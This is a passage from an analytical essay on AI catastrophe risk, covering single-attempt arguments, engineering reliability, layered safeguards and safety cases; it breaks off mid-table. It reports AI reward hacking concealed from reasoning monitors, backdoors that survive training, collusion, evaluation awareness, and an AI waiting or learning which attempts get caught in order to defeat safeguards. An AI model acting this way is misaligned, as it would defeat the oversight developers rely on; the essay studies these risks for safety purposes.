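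There might also be more than one critical try. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, expects several generations of AI in quick succession, each building the next and each bringing a new chance of disaster. In another comment on Yudkowsky's post, he guesses that a single critical try would succeed about two times in three if nothing else made it harder. If the tries were independent, the probability of at least one failure would be 1 − (2/3)², or 56%, for two tries and 70% for three. But they wouldn't be independent. If one company built every generation by similar methods, a method that worked once would be more likely to work again, so the combined risk would be lower than these figures.

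Kokotajlo argues, more usefully, that "first" and "critical" are both matters of degree. A realistic rehearsal makes an attempt less of a first, and safeguards that limit the damage make it less critical. High-reliability engineers do both, though for an interplanetary probe they have to do most of this work before launch.

### Out of reach

Yudkowsky describes two Mars missions. Viking 1 landed in 1976 and worked for six years. Its designers had built it to accept software updates by radio, so when its battery began to degrade, engineers could send new instructions for managing it. The update they sent on 11 November 1982 accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander could no longer receive a correction. The engineers tried to work out where the antenna might be pointing, but never regained contact.

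Viking 1 worked on Mars for six years, which is a success by any normal standard. But Yudkowsky argues that the lander was out of reach the whole time, even with a radio link. The link gave the engineers one way to repair mistakes, and they could also make mistakes when using it. AI developers can currently retrain or withdraw a model, but they would lose both options if a model could prevent them. One commenter objects that the Viking error was made on Earth and that more careful checking would have caught it. That is probably true, though people who had run the lander successfully for six years still missed it.

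NASA lost the Mars Observer much earlier. The project, approved in 1984, cost $813 million, and the spacecraft launched in September 1992. Controllers lost contact with it after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. According to Yudkowsky, fuel and oxidiser vapours most likely leaked slowly past a valve, collected in the feed lines, and exploded when the engine restarted.

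NASA's engineers knew the relevant physics and chemistry very well and could draw on earlier probes. But even if they had shaken the spacecraft, spun it in a centrifuge and put it in a vacuum chamber, they would not have reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity. Yudkowsky argues that AI developers understand their models far less well than NASA understood valves, and that an AI with real power would differ from one in a laboratory test much more than space differs from a vacuum chamber.

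Two missions are too few to show how often first attempts fail. A former aerospace engineer, commenting on the post, offers better evidence from cubesats, very small satellites that universities and companies assemble largely from ready-made parts. Up to about 2009, roughly half of them never made contact after launch or stopped working within days. The failure rate later dropped to about 20%, which the engineer attributes mostly to serious companies launching many copies and to beginners buying parts that had already flown. Much of the improvement therefore came from replacing first attempts with repeated ones.

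### How engineers succeed the first time

In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Byrnes describes what his colleagues did when they couldn't rely on repetition. He doesn't call himself an expert and wasn't on those projects, but he worked alongside the people who were.

They began with an exact purpose. A sensor had to report a certain quantity every so many milliseconds, with noise and drift within stated limits. They also knew the environment it would operate in, including temperatures, vibrations, loads and any adversaries who might interfere.

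The engineers modeled how the parts affected the whole device, including how likely a part was to fail and what would happen if it did. They used these models to decide where they needed a spare, a wider margin or regular inspections. They checked the models against detailed simulations and physical tests in heat, cold, vacuum and radiation.

Finally, they built the device with great care. They inspected it at each stage, from parts to sub-assemblies to the finished product, and used tedious checklists to avoid missing anything. Even then, nobody really counted on it working until it had passed realistic tests at full scale.

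Byrnes's colleagues built a sensor and electronics package for the Parker Solar Probe, which NASA launched in 2018 to fly through the sun's corona. They could expose the package to heat and to radiation on Earth, but not to the corona, so a full-scale test was impossible. The probe first entered the corona in 2021, and Byrnes says the package "worked great".

People can build something new that works the first time it matters, but the probe's engineers had two advantages. Heat and radiation affect materials by the same laws near the sun as in a laboratory, so the engineers' models remained valid in conditions where nobody had tested them. The probe also approached the sun gradually, using flybys of Venus to shrink its orbit over several years, and each closer pass gave the engineers readings from slightly harsher conditions.

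The method doesn't guarantee success. NASA used much of it on the Mars Observer, and the mission still failed. Byrnes calls these practices the "bare minimum" for making a first attempt very difficult instead of hopeless.

### An AI that runs a company

The practices start with a specification, and Achiam wanted AI developers to start there too. He imagined hundreds of pages setting out specific behaviours and error tolerances for each area of use. Byrnes replies with the example of an "AGI Jeff Bezos", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means an AI about as capable as the most capable people. Bezos made about $250 billion by founding and running Amazon, so an owner of such an AI would want it to do the same.

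Nobody can say what this AI should be doing on a given afternoon ten years from now. When Bezos started Amazon in 1994, no one could have specified how to run a modern cloud-computing business, because he and his employees had yet to invent it. The AI's owner would be paying for comparable work, which nobody could specify in advance. The AI would use ideas that don't exist yet, in a world that it and other AIs had changed, and would make decisions too quickly for people to check.

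Byrnes still sees a need for rigour, because such AIs will have to make acceptable decisions the first time they spread around the world and have an opportunity to entrench their power, just as the solar sensor had to work in the corona. He suggests that a specification would have to describe an AI's motivation or disposition instead of its actions. He doesn't know what tests would go with such a specification, and says nobody is close to having them.

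Several of Byrnes's readers replied that developers need only specify what the AI must *not* do. One pointed out that the law already describes what a human Bezos may not do, and another recommended STPA, in which engineers start from the outcomes they want to prevent.

Byrnes argues that making the list of rules longer would not help, because an AI that obeys only the letter of the rules will find loopholes in a list of any length. If the AI obeys their spirit, the single rule "Don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages.

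The first half of this argument is persuasive, but the second is too hasty. A well-meaning doctor who moves to a new country still has to learn its prescribing rules. A long specification also gives outsiders something to check the AI's behaviour against. But both benefits depend on the AI already wanting to comply, and Byrnes is right that writing more pages doesn't make it want to.

Another reader proposed starting with narrower tasks, such as making a language model resist certain kinds of attack 99.99% of the time, just as car makers build reliable brakes without first solving every problem of road traffic. Byrnes objects that this is like engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres per hour. That car may fail in cold rain at high speed, even if it is the only one on the road. He distinguishes reliability, which is steady performance in familiar conditions, from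 robustness, which is performance that holds up when conditions change.

A small calculation shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose an AI handles all ordinary requests correctly but fails on every request of one unusual kind. If 1 in 10,000 test requests is of that kind, testers will measure a reliability of 99.99%. If 1 in 10 requests is of that kind in actual use, reliability drops to 90%, although the AI hasn't changed at all. In general:

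failure rate in use = sum over all situations of (share of use × failure rate in that situation)

If the only change is how often each situation occurs, testers who know the failure rate for each situation can recalculate the total. But they have no failure rate for a situation that never came up in testing, and more tests of the old kind won't supply one. They need to understand the system well enough to predict how it will behave in new conditions, as the sensor's designers could by using physics.

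Limiting AI to narrow tasks would still be a real solution for anyone willing to stop there. One of Byrnes's readers suggests using the most capable AIs only in controlled settings, for instance to write mathematical proofs that others can verify. Engineers would again have an exact purpose and a known environment to design for, though they would also have to be sure that the AI stayed inside that environment. But developers have an enormous economic incentive to go further and build AIs that can run companies on their own.

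### Specifications and constitutions

Since Achiam made his appeal, AI companies have started writing long documents about how their models should behave. A commenter on Byrnes's essay says that writing such a specification is a large part of safety work on systems like ChatGPT. The specification covers what the model should do when somebody asks for a bioweapon or medical advice, or asks whether it is conscious, and it grows as models become more capable. The commenter thinks Byrnes's view can seem counterintuitive partly because people see specifications working on present models and distrust abstract arguments that future models will be different.

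*Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, January 2026) replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. When aims conflict, Claude should generally prioritize safety, which Anthropic defines as not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development.

| | Sensor specification | Specification of AI behaviour | AI constitution |
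|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Numerical limits on output | Desired responses to kinds of request | Values, reasons and priorities, with some firm rules |
| In a new situation | Engineers make no promise outside the stated conditions | Writers add a case, or the model extends the existing ones | The model applies the reasons itself |
| How people check compliance | Measurement | Comparing responses with the text | Comparing behaviour with the text and inferring motives |

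The constitution is closer to what Byrnes asks for, since it deals with an AI's disposition. A reader who has engineered systems for human spaceflight asked him whether it was a step in the right direction. It probably is, but the hardest task is in the last row of the table. A developer can't measure whether a model has adopted a value the way an engineer measures a sensor's drift, and has to infer it from behaviour in situations the model has already met.

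The priority on oversight also shows that Anthropic isn't counting on getting everything right the first time. Anthropic says it prioritizes oversight because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. If a model accepts correction, its developers can fix other mistakes later, so this trait serves the same purpose as Viking 1's antenna. It is also the one trait that developers can't safely get wrong, because a model without it could resist being corrected.

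### Does gradual progress help?

If each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can test it, correct what they find and move on to the next. Christiano expects people to learn a great deal about alignment in this way. Marks wrote in an earlier comment that AIs may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to practise dealing with deception. A commenter on *The Problem*, an essay on the danger of superintelligence, personally estimated that three years of working with near-human AI would make a takeover about a third as likely.

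Byrnes replies that distribution shift remains even when capability rises smoothly. He expects the process to end with millions of AIs that are as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, think much faster than people, share what they learn and can restructure the world if they choose. Developers cannot put such a population in a sandbox beforehand and see what it does with real power. He compares the small steps to testing atomic bombs of increasing size to find out whether a large one would ignite the atmosphere. In his comment on Yudkowsky's post, he says people sometimes put their hope in gradual progress without explaining clearly and plausibly how the earlier steps make the later ones safer.

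That is a reasonable demand, and sometimes people can meet it. A model that deceives clumsily gives researchers something to study, and a method for detecting deception may keep working for several generations. But it can also fail at a step from one generation to the next that looks no larger than the others. Kokotajlo lists several things that could change along the way, such as the training process, the ideas an AI encounters while working with thousands of copies of itself, and its ability to tell a test from reality.

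Yudkowsky answers gradualism with the example of the fall of France in 1940. French commanders expected a German army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the forests of the Ardennes, but the Germans crossed faster. The invasion was gradual, with one battalion following another, but France couldn't redesign its defences between battalions. Some readers object that Yudkowsky misunderstands the purpose of the Maginot Line, the fortifications along the French border, though they don't think this ruins the comparison.

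A commenter interested in control theory argues that the outcome depends on how fast a system goes off course compared with how fast its controllers can notice and correct it. Both sides could use this framing. Viking 1's controllers lost their only means of correction. The Mars Observer drifted towards failure unnoticed for eleven months, and France misjudged both speeds. On this view, gradual progress helps if people can see what is going wrong and have time to act, and the number of steps hardly matters.

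As Byrnes accepts, an AI that tried to take over might also have only one chance, and could fail. But both sides in a war are in that position, and one of them usually wins. Carlsmith suggests that people might catch an AI in the attempt and learn from it, but Byrnes doubts that one failed attempt would lead to lasting protection against the next. An AI that understood the risk of being caught would have a reason to wait until its chances were better.

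How much time people will have depends partly on whether AI starts to build its own successors. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that the resulting acceleration would leave no time for "slow trial and error". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged from 2021 to 2025. It adds that an AI that can design and develop its successor entirely on its own doesn't exist yet and isn't inevitable.

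### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that people will have a good deal of time. They use "normal" to mean that people can and should remain in control of AI, and that this won't require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They still consider AI important, and compare it to electricity.

Their argument depends on distinguishing four stages that people often treat as one. Researchers invent new AI methods, companies turn them into products, individuals and firms adopt those products, and society slowly reorganises around them. Methods can advance suddenly, but the later stages have their own limits on how fast they can happen. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had barely raised productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their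 buildings and the way people worked in them.

The limits are strictest where mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better than any human at chess after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and feedback, but they took more than two decades because letting them learn by crashing would have been too dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of prediction software for decisions about people, such as estimating the risk that someone will commit a crime. Most still used decades-old statistical techniques.

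They also describe a case of distribution shift. The medical software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions in validation had partly relied on the doctor's diagnosis. The failure was serious, but hospitals could detect it and stop relying on the tool. Similarly, regulators introduced new curbs on automated trading after the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010.

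Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience, preparing institutions to respond quickly to harms that nobody predicted instead of trying to prevent every harm. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

Resilience is a good policy for failures that institutions survive. It would come too late for the failure Yudkowsky has in mind, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim otherwise. They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent, and say they don't know what will come after the advanced but controllable AI they describe. So they argue that we won't face a single-chance situation in the foreseeable future, and their essay offers little guidance on how to handle one.

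Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor answered their critics in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), arguing that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, which leaves many opportunities to intervene. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had been surprised that they hardly discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI. They replied that it wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because an AI can't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. In a footnote, they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if somebody achieved recursive self-improvement.

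That condition has since become more prominent. In the July talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. In a separate note about Anthropic's data on automation, he argues that handing tasks to AI is a long way from automating research, and further still from an intelligence explosion. He expects people to keep the work that is hard to define as a task, and he welcomes the slowdown this would cause because it leaves people enough points at which to exercise control. He thinks regulators should concentrate on full recursive self-improvement, which could destroy that balance.

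The weakest part of the case is the claim that risks arise only in deployment. Mythos 5 affected real people and organisations while AISI was only testing it. A developer can also use a new model for its own research long before any customer or regulator sees it, and the slow pace at which hospitals and factories adopt technology does not limit this internal use. Still, the AISI testers had left internet access on, an ordinary mistake that can be fixed by ordinary means. The incident weakens the distinction between development and deployment more than it weakens the belief that people can keep control.

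### What would count as evidence

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides what he calls the superintelligence perspective into three claims: that AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence about electricity and hospitals mainly counts against the third claim, and the single-chance argument doesn't depend on that claim. A superintelligence could become able to take power while most businesses were still working out how to use older models, so slow adoption alone wouldn't show that developers will get a second chance.

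The lack of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence, because both sides expected none by now. Yudkowsky thinks AI is survivable until it can overpower people, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it will stay survivable. Chernobyl-type reactors, similarly, ran for years before one exploded.

A more informative test would be whether safety methods keep working as models improve. Researchers could predict in writing how a method will perform on a much more capable model, in a kind of situation that no earlier model has faced, and then test the prediction. If they were repeatedly right, for reasons they had stated beforehand, they would be gaining the kind of understanding that Byrnes's colleagues had. It would also favour the gradualists if developers caught deception early, while it was still clumsy, and fixed it permanently.

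Yudkowsky's view would gain support if safety methods failed without warning after a modest increase in capability, or if a model behaved well for a long time and then misbehaved at its first real opportunity. The evidence from current models is inconclusive, because AISI and Anthropic disagree about why the models after Mythos 5 behaved better.

Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book says the book can't settle what will happen before the first superhuman AI. How AI companies do their research will show part of the answer. People have a chance to correct mistakes between one model and the next if they still set the direction of the research, examine the results and can stop the work. They lose that chance if AI designs, trains and approves its successors without them, which both Narayanan and Yudkowsky would regard as dangerous.

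## Do layers of safeguards hold against a system that can plan?

Whether the developers of a superintelligence get a second chance after a mistake depends partly on the safeguards that keep it from becoming a disaster. Engineers who can't make any single safeguard reliable enough usually install several. A nuclear plant has instruments that detect trouble, emergency cooling, a containment building, and a plan for evacuating people nearby if all of that fails. This approach is called defence in depth, and practically every safety-critical industry uses some version of it, according to an overview cited in Dung and Mai's *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025).

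The psychologist James Reason pictured safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese in a row. The holes in each slice are the conditions in which that safeguard fails, and an accident gets through only where the holes line up.

AI developers have adopted layered safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes four layers: training the model to behave as intended, limiting what it can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring for unusual behaviour so that staff can intervene. If one layer fails, the others should prevent the harm, reduce it or alert someone, according to the Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

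### What independence is worth

If three layers each fail 1 time in 100, for unrelated reasons, they all fail together 1 time in 100 × 100 × 100, or once in a million. The method is attractive because no single layer has to be very good. Dung and Mai give a more extreme example, in which ten techniques that each fail 1 time in 10 all fail together only once in 10 billion. But if the ten always fail on the same occasions, they all fail together 1 time in 10, and a single technique that fails 1 time in 100 would be better than all ten combined.

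Real safeguards are usually somewhere in between. Reliability engineers often estimate the fraction of each layer's failures, β, that comes from a cause common to all of them. If each layer fails with probability p, the chance that all three fail is about:

βp + ((1 − β)p)³

When p is 1/100 and β is 1/10, the first term is 1 in 1,000 and the second is less than 1 in a million. The total is therefore about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times higher than for independent layers. Adding seven more layers with the same weakness would hardly change it. Making every layer ten times more reliable would lower it only to 1 in 10,000, whereas independent layers would reach 1 in a billion.

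A fourth layer that fails 1 time in 10, for reasons unrelated to the other layers' failures, would help as much as that tenfold improvement in the other three. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails differently from the others over one that fails less often.

A common cause can be a physical event. In 2011 a tsunami knocked out nearly all the backup generators for the six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi. It was more than twice as high as the plant's designers had allowed for. Layers that share no equipment can also fail together, because the same situation is difficult for all of them. Suppose each of three layers normally fails 1 time in 100, but 1 situation in 100 is strange enough that each fails half the time. Testers who examined a single layer would measure a failure rate of about 1.5%. Assuming the layers fail independently, they would calculate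 that all three fail about 3 times in a million. The true figure is about 1,250 in a million, almost all of it from the strange situations.

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment on whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities had written 27 programs from one specification, each working separately, and Knight and Leveson ran the programs on a million test inputs. Most were very reliable, but several failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

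Engineers try to avoid shared weaknesses by building the layers on different principles, a practice they call diversity. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend diversity for AI. They also recommend "guards", components that check an untrusted component while it runs and that engineers can verify much more thoroughly. A nuclear plant's protection system similarly keeps pressure, temperature, neutron flux and coolant flow within set limits without needing detailed readings from inside the core.

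A guard like this would suit an AI whose task has a measurable safe region, such as holding an airplane between two altitudes. It's much less clear what a guard should measure when the AI gives advice or writes software. Developers can use another AI model to judge the output, but two models trained on similar data with similar methods may make mistakes in the same situations.

### Do alignment techniques fail together?

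Leonard Dung and Florian Mai, of the universities of Bochum and Bonn, examined whether techniques for aligning AI have the independence that defence in depth requires. They chose seven:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): people rate a model's outputs, and developers train it to produce what people rate highly.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF): an AI gives some or all of the ratings, following principles that people have written.
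- Weak-to-strong generalisation: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that it will perform better than the supervisor.
- Debate: two AIs argue opposite sides of a question, and a human judge picks the winner.
- Iterated amplification: a person divides a hard task among weaker AIs, developers train a better AI on the results, and the process repeats.
- Representation engineering: researchers find patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and adjust them.
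- Scientist AI: a proposed kind of system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals.

They then listed seven conditions that might defeat such a technique. For each of the 49 combinations, they argued from existing literature, without running experiments, about whether the condition would create a non-negligible chance of failure.

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
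| Developers won't or can't pay the technique's cost, including lost performance | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| The model learns early in training to pretend that it is aligned | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude with one another | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
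| Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, causes broad misbehaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| The model carries its alignment training over to new situations in a dangerous way | All except Scientist AI | |

Dung and Mai mark 27 of the 49 combinations as vulnerable and three as unclear. The three techniques that are easiest to add to today's models, RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation, share five of the seven conditions. This is because all three use feedback to adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities, and that feedback is useful only if the supervisor can recognise good work. Combining all three would therefore give a developer much less protection than three independent layers would.

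Debate and representation engineering make a better pair, because dangerous generalisation is the only condition that could make both fail. But nobody had demonstrated debate in training a highly capable general model, and Dung and Mai don't know whether the two techniques are compatible. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of the failure conditions, but private companies would probably refuse to bear the cost. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might bear it. They also propose keeping some techniques in reserve, such as a training method that makes AIs less likely to resist shutdown, in case a particular problem becomes serious.

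These results are Dung and Mai's own judgements, which they call exploratory and uncertain. Their table and text are inconsistent about whether deception and collusion could defeat iterated amplification. More importantly, two techniques that share a weakness won't necessarily fail on the same occasion, so nobody can calculate β from the table. Dung and Mai do cite some experimental evidence. Hubinger and colleagues gave models a "backdoor", a phrase that triggered bad behaviour, and found that three standard training techniques could fail to remove it even in combination.

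Dung and Mai's study covers only techniques that shape the model itself, which is one of OpenAI's four layers. It leaves out monitoring and safety tests, but Dung and Mai consider these promising for defence in depth because they work so differently from the techniques studied.

OpenAI's other layers vary in how independent they are of alignment. While OpenAI is training and testing a model, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it can't yet count on alignment by itself to prevent harm. When employees start using the model for ordinary work, OpenAI shifts towards alignment, blocking and monitoring. After public release, it also relies on investigating misuse. One of the 2026 incidents showed that isolation wasn't sufficient by itself either, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

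OpenAI also tests how easily it can monitor each model. 日本時事新聞 explains that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that doesn't. If a model learned to hide its intentions, alignment training, monitoring, and the tests OpenAI uses to decide whether the model is ready for the next stage would all weaken together. Isolation depends much less on the model's honesty, but OpenAI relies less on isolation as more people use the model.

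### When one safeguard weakens another

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example of one safeguard interfering with another. AI models sometimes "reward hack", which means they score well in training by taking a shortcut the developers didn't intend. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, Google accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the report's results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

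During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen what looked like a large improvement. But features typical of hacking became 26% more common in the solutions, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the frequency of those words stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

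If hacking rose in step with the telltale features, for every 100 hacks at the start of the run there would have been 126 at the end. The number that the model mentioned would have dropped only from 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

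This was a small run with a present-day model, and Google did discover the problem because it could recognise hacking from the solutions without relying on the model's own account. That is a good argument for diverse layers. But the calculation behind defence in depth doesn't account for a safeguard that makes another one worse. The same result can also occur without a model that plans to deceive anyone. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so it can produce a model that exploits a gap between two safeguards even if nobody, including the model, was looking for one.

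### Faults and opponents

Safety engineers can multiply the failure probabilities of separate safeguards because most faults occur regardless of whether the other safeguards are working. A pump doesn't break down because its spare is under repair, but a burglar may well wait until the owners are away. Security engineers therefore assume that an opponent is looking for a combination of weaknesses that gets past every safeguard. They care less about how often those weaknesses coincide by chance than about whether the opponent could find them, and how much effort it would take.

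The Swiss cheese model was designed for accidental faults. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsafe at any AUC* that it treats failure as random, and that multiplying small failure probabilities can give people a false sense of control. They prefer to study how the technology, the people and the organisation affect one another. But their approach also generally assumes that the people who run a system act in good faith and try to avoid failure. That is reasonable for pilots and reactor operators, but it leaves open what to do about an AI that is trying to defeat its safeguards.

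Three layers of safeguards lose most of their combined strength if an opponent can find out which layer stopped it and work on that one, just as a combination lock does if each dial clicks at the right position. A lock with three dials of 100 positions each has a million combinations, but the clicks let a burglar solve the dials one at a time, in at most 300 tries.

Monitoring can restore much of that strength. If a guard noticed only 1% of wrong tries, the burglar would make 300 wrong tries unseen about 5% of the time. So even a mediocre monitor is valuable if somebody acts on its alarms. But a burglar who had studied the same kind of lock at home might need only two or three tries. Similarly, a superintelligence might be able to work out a great deal about its safeguards before testing any of them.

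### An attacker of stated strength

Nuclear plants have to withstand both natural hazards and sabotage. Engineers design for the worst earthquakes and floods in the plant's design basis. For sabotage, regulators use a "design basis threat", a description of the attacker that the plant's security force must be able to defeat.

The American version assumes well-trained, dedicated attackers who are willing to kill or be killed. They have suitable weapons and vehicles, and may have help from someone inside the plant. It also covers cyberattacks and an insider acting without outside help. The government keeps the details confidential. Each plant's guards have to defend it against a mock attack at least once every three years.

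A design basis threat specifies the attacker a plant must be able to defeat. People can test whether a plant meets that standard, while the general question of whether it is secure has no definite answer. The design basis threat also divides responsibility between the plant's owner and the government. US regulations don't require the owner to defend the plant against an enemy state, because that is the government's job.

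Nobody can write an equivalent description of a superintelligence. Security experts can describe human attackers because they know roughly how fast people work, what they can carry and how well they can plan. A list of what a much more capable opponent might do would include only what the people writing it had thought of. Developers couldn't stage a realistic mock attack either, because no person could play the attacker. Another AI might be able to, but the developers would need to know it was really trying, and evaluation awareness makes that hard to establish. If the system turned out to be stronger than they had assumed, there might be no government able to take over the defence.

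Engineers may still be able to limit an opponent's resources, even when nobody can say how skilled it is. However clever an AI is, it can't do more computation than its chips allow or send more data than its connections can carry. The calculation that ruled out igniting the atmosphere also relied on an upper limit. Cryptographers design codes to resist people cleverer than themselves by assuming a limit on how much computation an attacker can do. But most codes are secure only if no fast method of breaking them exists.

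Limits on resources are less useful for a system whose output people want to act on. A developer can measure how many words an AI sends, but not how much harm they could do by counting them. One page might contain a harmless recipe, or advice that persuades a government to make a disastrous mistake. A superintelligence cut off from everyone would be easier to secure but useless, so its owners would always have a reason to loosen the limits.

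### Does the AI have to be an opponent?

Many people doubt that developers should think of AI as an adversary. Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that AI is so alien that traditional safety concepts won't work on it. They also object to treating AI as a disaster in itself, especially when this draws attention away from how real systems and organisations fail. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly thought that the commitments AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul focused too narrowly on malicious users of powerful future systems. They argued that imperfect AI could seriously damage society without malice from anyone.

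The adversarial picture predicts that capable AIs will seek power more or less without limit. Some critics also argue that this hasn't happened, and that its absence is evidence against the picture. It is evidence, but its strength depends on when the signs should have appeared. Suppose AI that was never going to become adversarial would show no clear signs. If the adversarial picture gave a 50% chance of clear signs by now, seeing none should halve its odds. If it predicts that an AI would hide such aims until it was strong, and so gives only a 10% chance of clear signs by now, its odds should drop by just a tenth. The incidents of 2026 are hard to count for either side, since a model that gets around a restriction to finish its task is disobeying its developers but isn't necessarily seeking power.

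Developers can use security methods without first settling whether a model will act as an opponent. Banks require two signatures for large payments without assuming that their employees are thieves. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* is similarly cautious about assuming "alignment by default", and treats lessons from earlier models as useful but not definitive. The main objection to such precautions is that every layer makes a model slower, more expensive or less useful, and a company that expects no opponent will be reluctant to accept those drawbacks.

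If an AI turned out to be an opponent, its developers would have advantages that nobody has had over a human opponent, such as a spy. They choose what it learns and what it can remember. To help detect hostile behavior, they can copy it, put the copies through the same situation a thousand times with one detail changed, and look inside it while it works. They can also retrain it or turn it off.

Control over an AI's memory is especially valuable. The burglar can solve the clicking lock in 300 tries because each try builds on the last. If an AI forgets every attempt and its copies can't share information, it can't use a failed attempt to improve the next one. This helps less against a superintelligence that can work out how to get past the safeguards by reasoning alone. Developers can also accidentally undermine this protection by training a model on what their monitors catch, which may teach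 it which attempts get caught even if it remembers none of them.

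## Can a safety case be written for a superintelligence?

A developer with several layers of safeguards still has to convince somebody that they are enough. In many dangerous industries, operators do this with a safety case, an argument that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use and environment. It is the last of Bloomfield and Rushby's eight steps. AI companies have begun to adopt the idea. OpenAI now wants a safety case, or something close to it, before it continues any major run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for good results.

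### From reactors to paper safety

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York date the first formal safety cases to 1965, when Britain introduced them for its nuclear industry. Other industries often adopted them after a disaster. Explosions on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, and 1992 regulations required offshore operators in British waters to write safety cases. Carmakers, hospitals and the owners of high-rise buildings now write them too.

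Under this system, the regulator sets a goal, and the operator decides how to meet it and argues that it has done so. This suits a new technology, because nobody can write detailed rules for a machine that doesn't exist yet. The drawback is that it can be hard to tell a bad argument from a good one.

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which contractors had helped to write in 2004 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the inquiry into the crash, says the exercise produced a large amount of paper declaring the aircraft safe "when manifestly it was not". The writers missed obvious risks, assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and made too little use of what its operators knew. He calls the result "paper safety" and recommended renaming the documents "Risk Cases".

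### A short case for an AI model

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three kinds of parts in a safety case for AI. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence establishes a fact, such as the result of a test. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

Suppose a company wants to offer a new model to the public for six months. A very short case about one danger might look like this:

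- Main claim: in those six months, the model will not cause a cyberattack that does more than $1 billion in damage.
- Argument: such an attack could happen in two ways. A user could get the model to help, or the model could attack on its own initiative. The company argues against each.
- Subclaim about users: the model can't give anyone enough help for an attack on that scale. Evidence: security experts gave it 50 realistic hacking tasks, and it completed three.
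- Subclaim about the model: it won't attack on its own initiative. Evidence: it had the opportunity in 10,000 simulated jobs and never did.

The case has several holes. A thief could steal the model and run it without the company's safeguards, so the two ways listed in the case aren't the only ones. The experts may have underestimated the model because they gave it poor tools or because it wasn't trying. The 10,000 jobs show little if the model recognised them as simulations. But a reviewer can find these holes quickly because the company has written down each step. If the company had said only that it had tested the model extensively, the reviewer would have had nothing specific to challenge.

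Both subclaims also lack an argument of their own. The company goes straight from three tasks out of 50 to a statement about billion-dollar attacks. Feakins and colleagues found the same gap in a published template for AI. The template offers only evidence, and no argument, for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

### Which arguments survive as AI improves?

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the possible arguments into four kinds.

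| Argument | What the developer claims | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The AI couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried | Tests of dangerous abilities |
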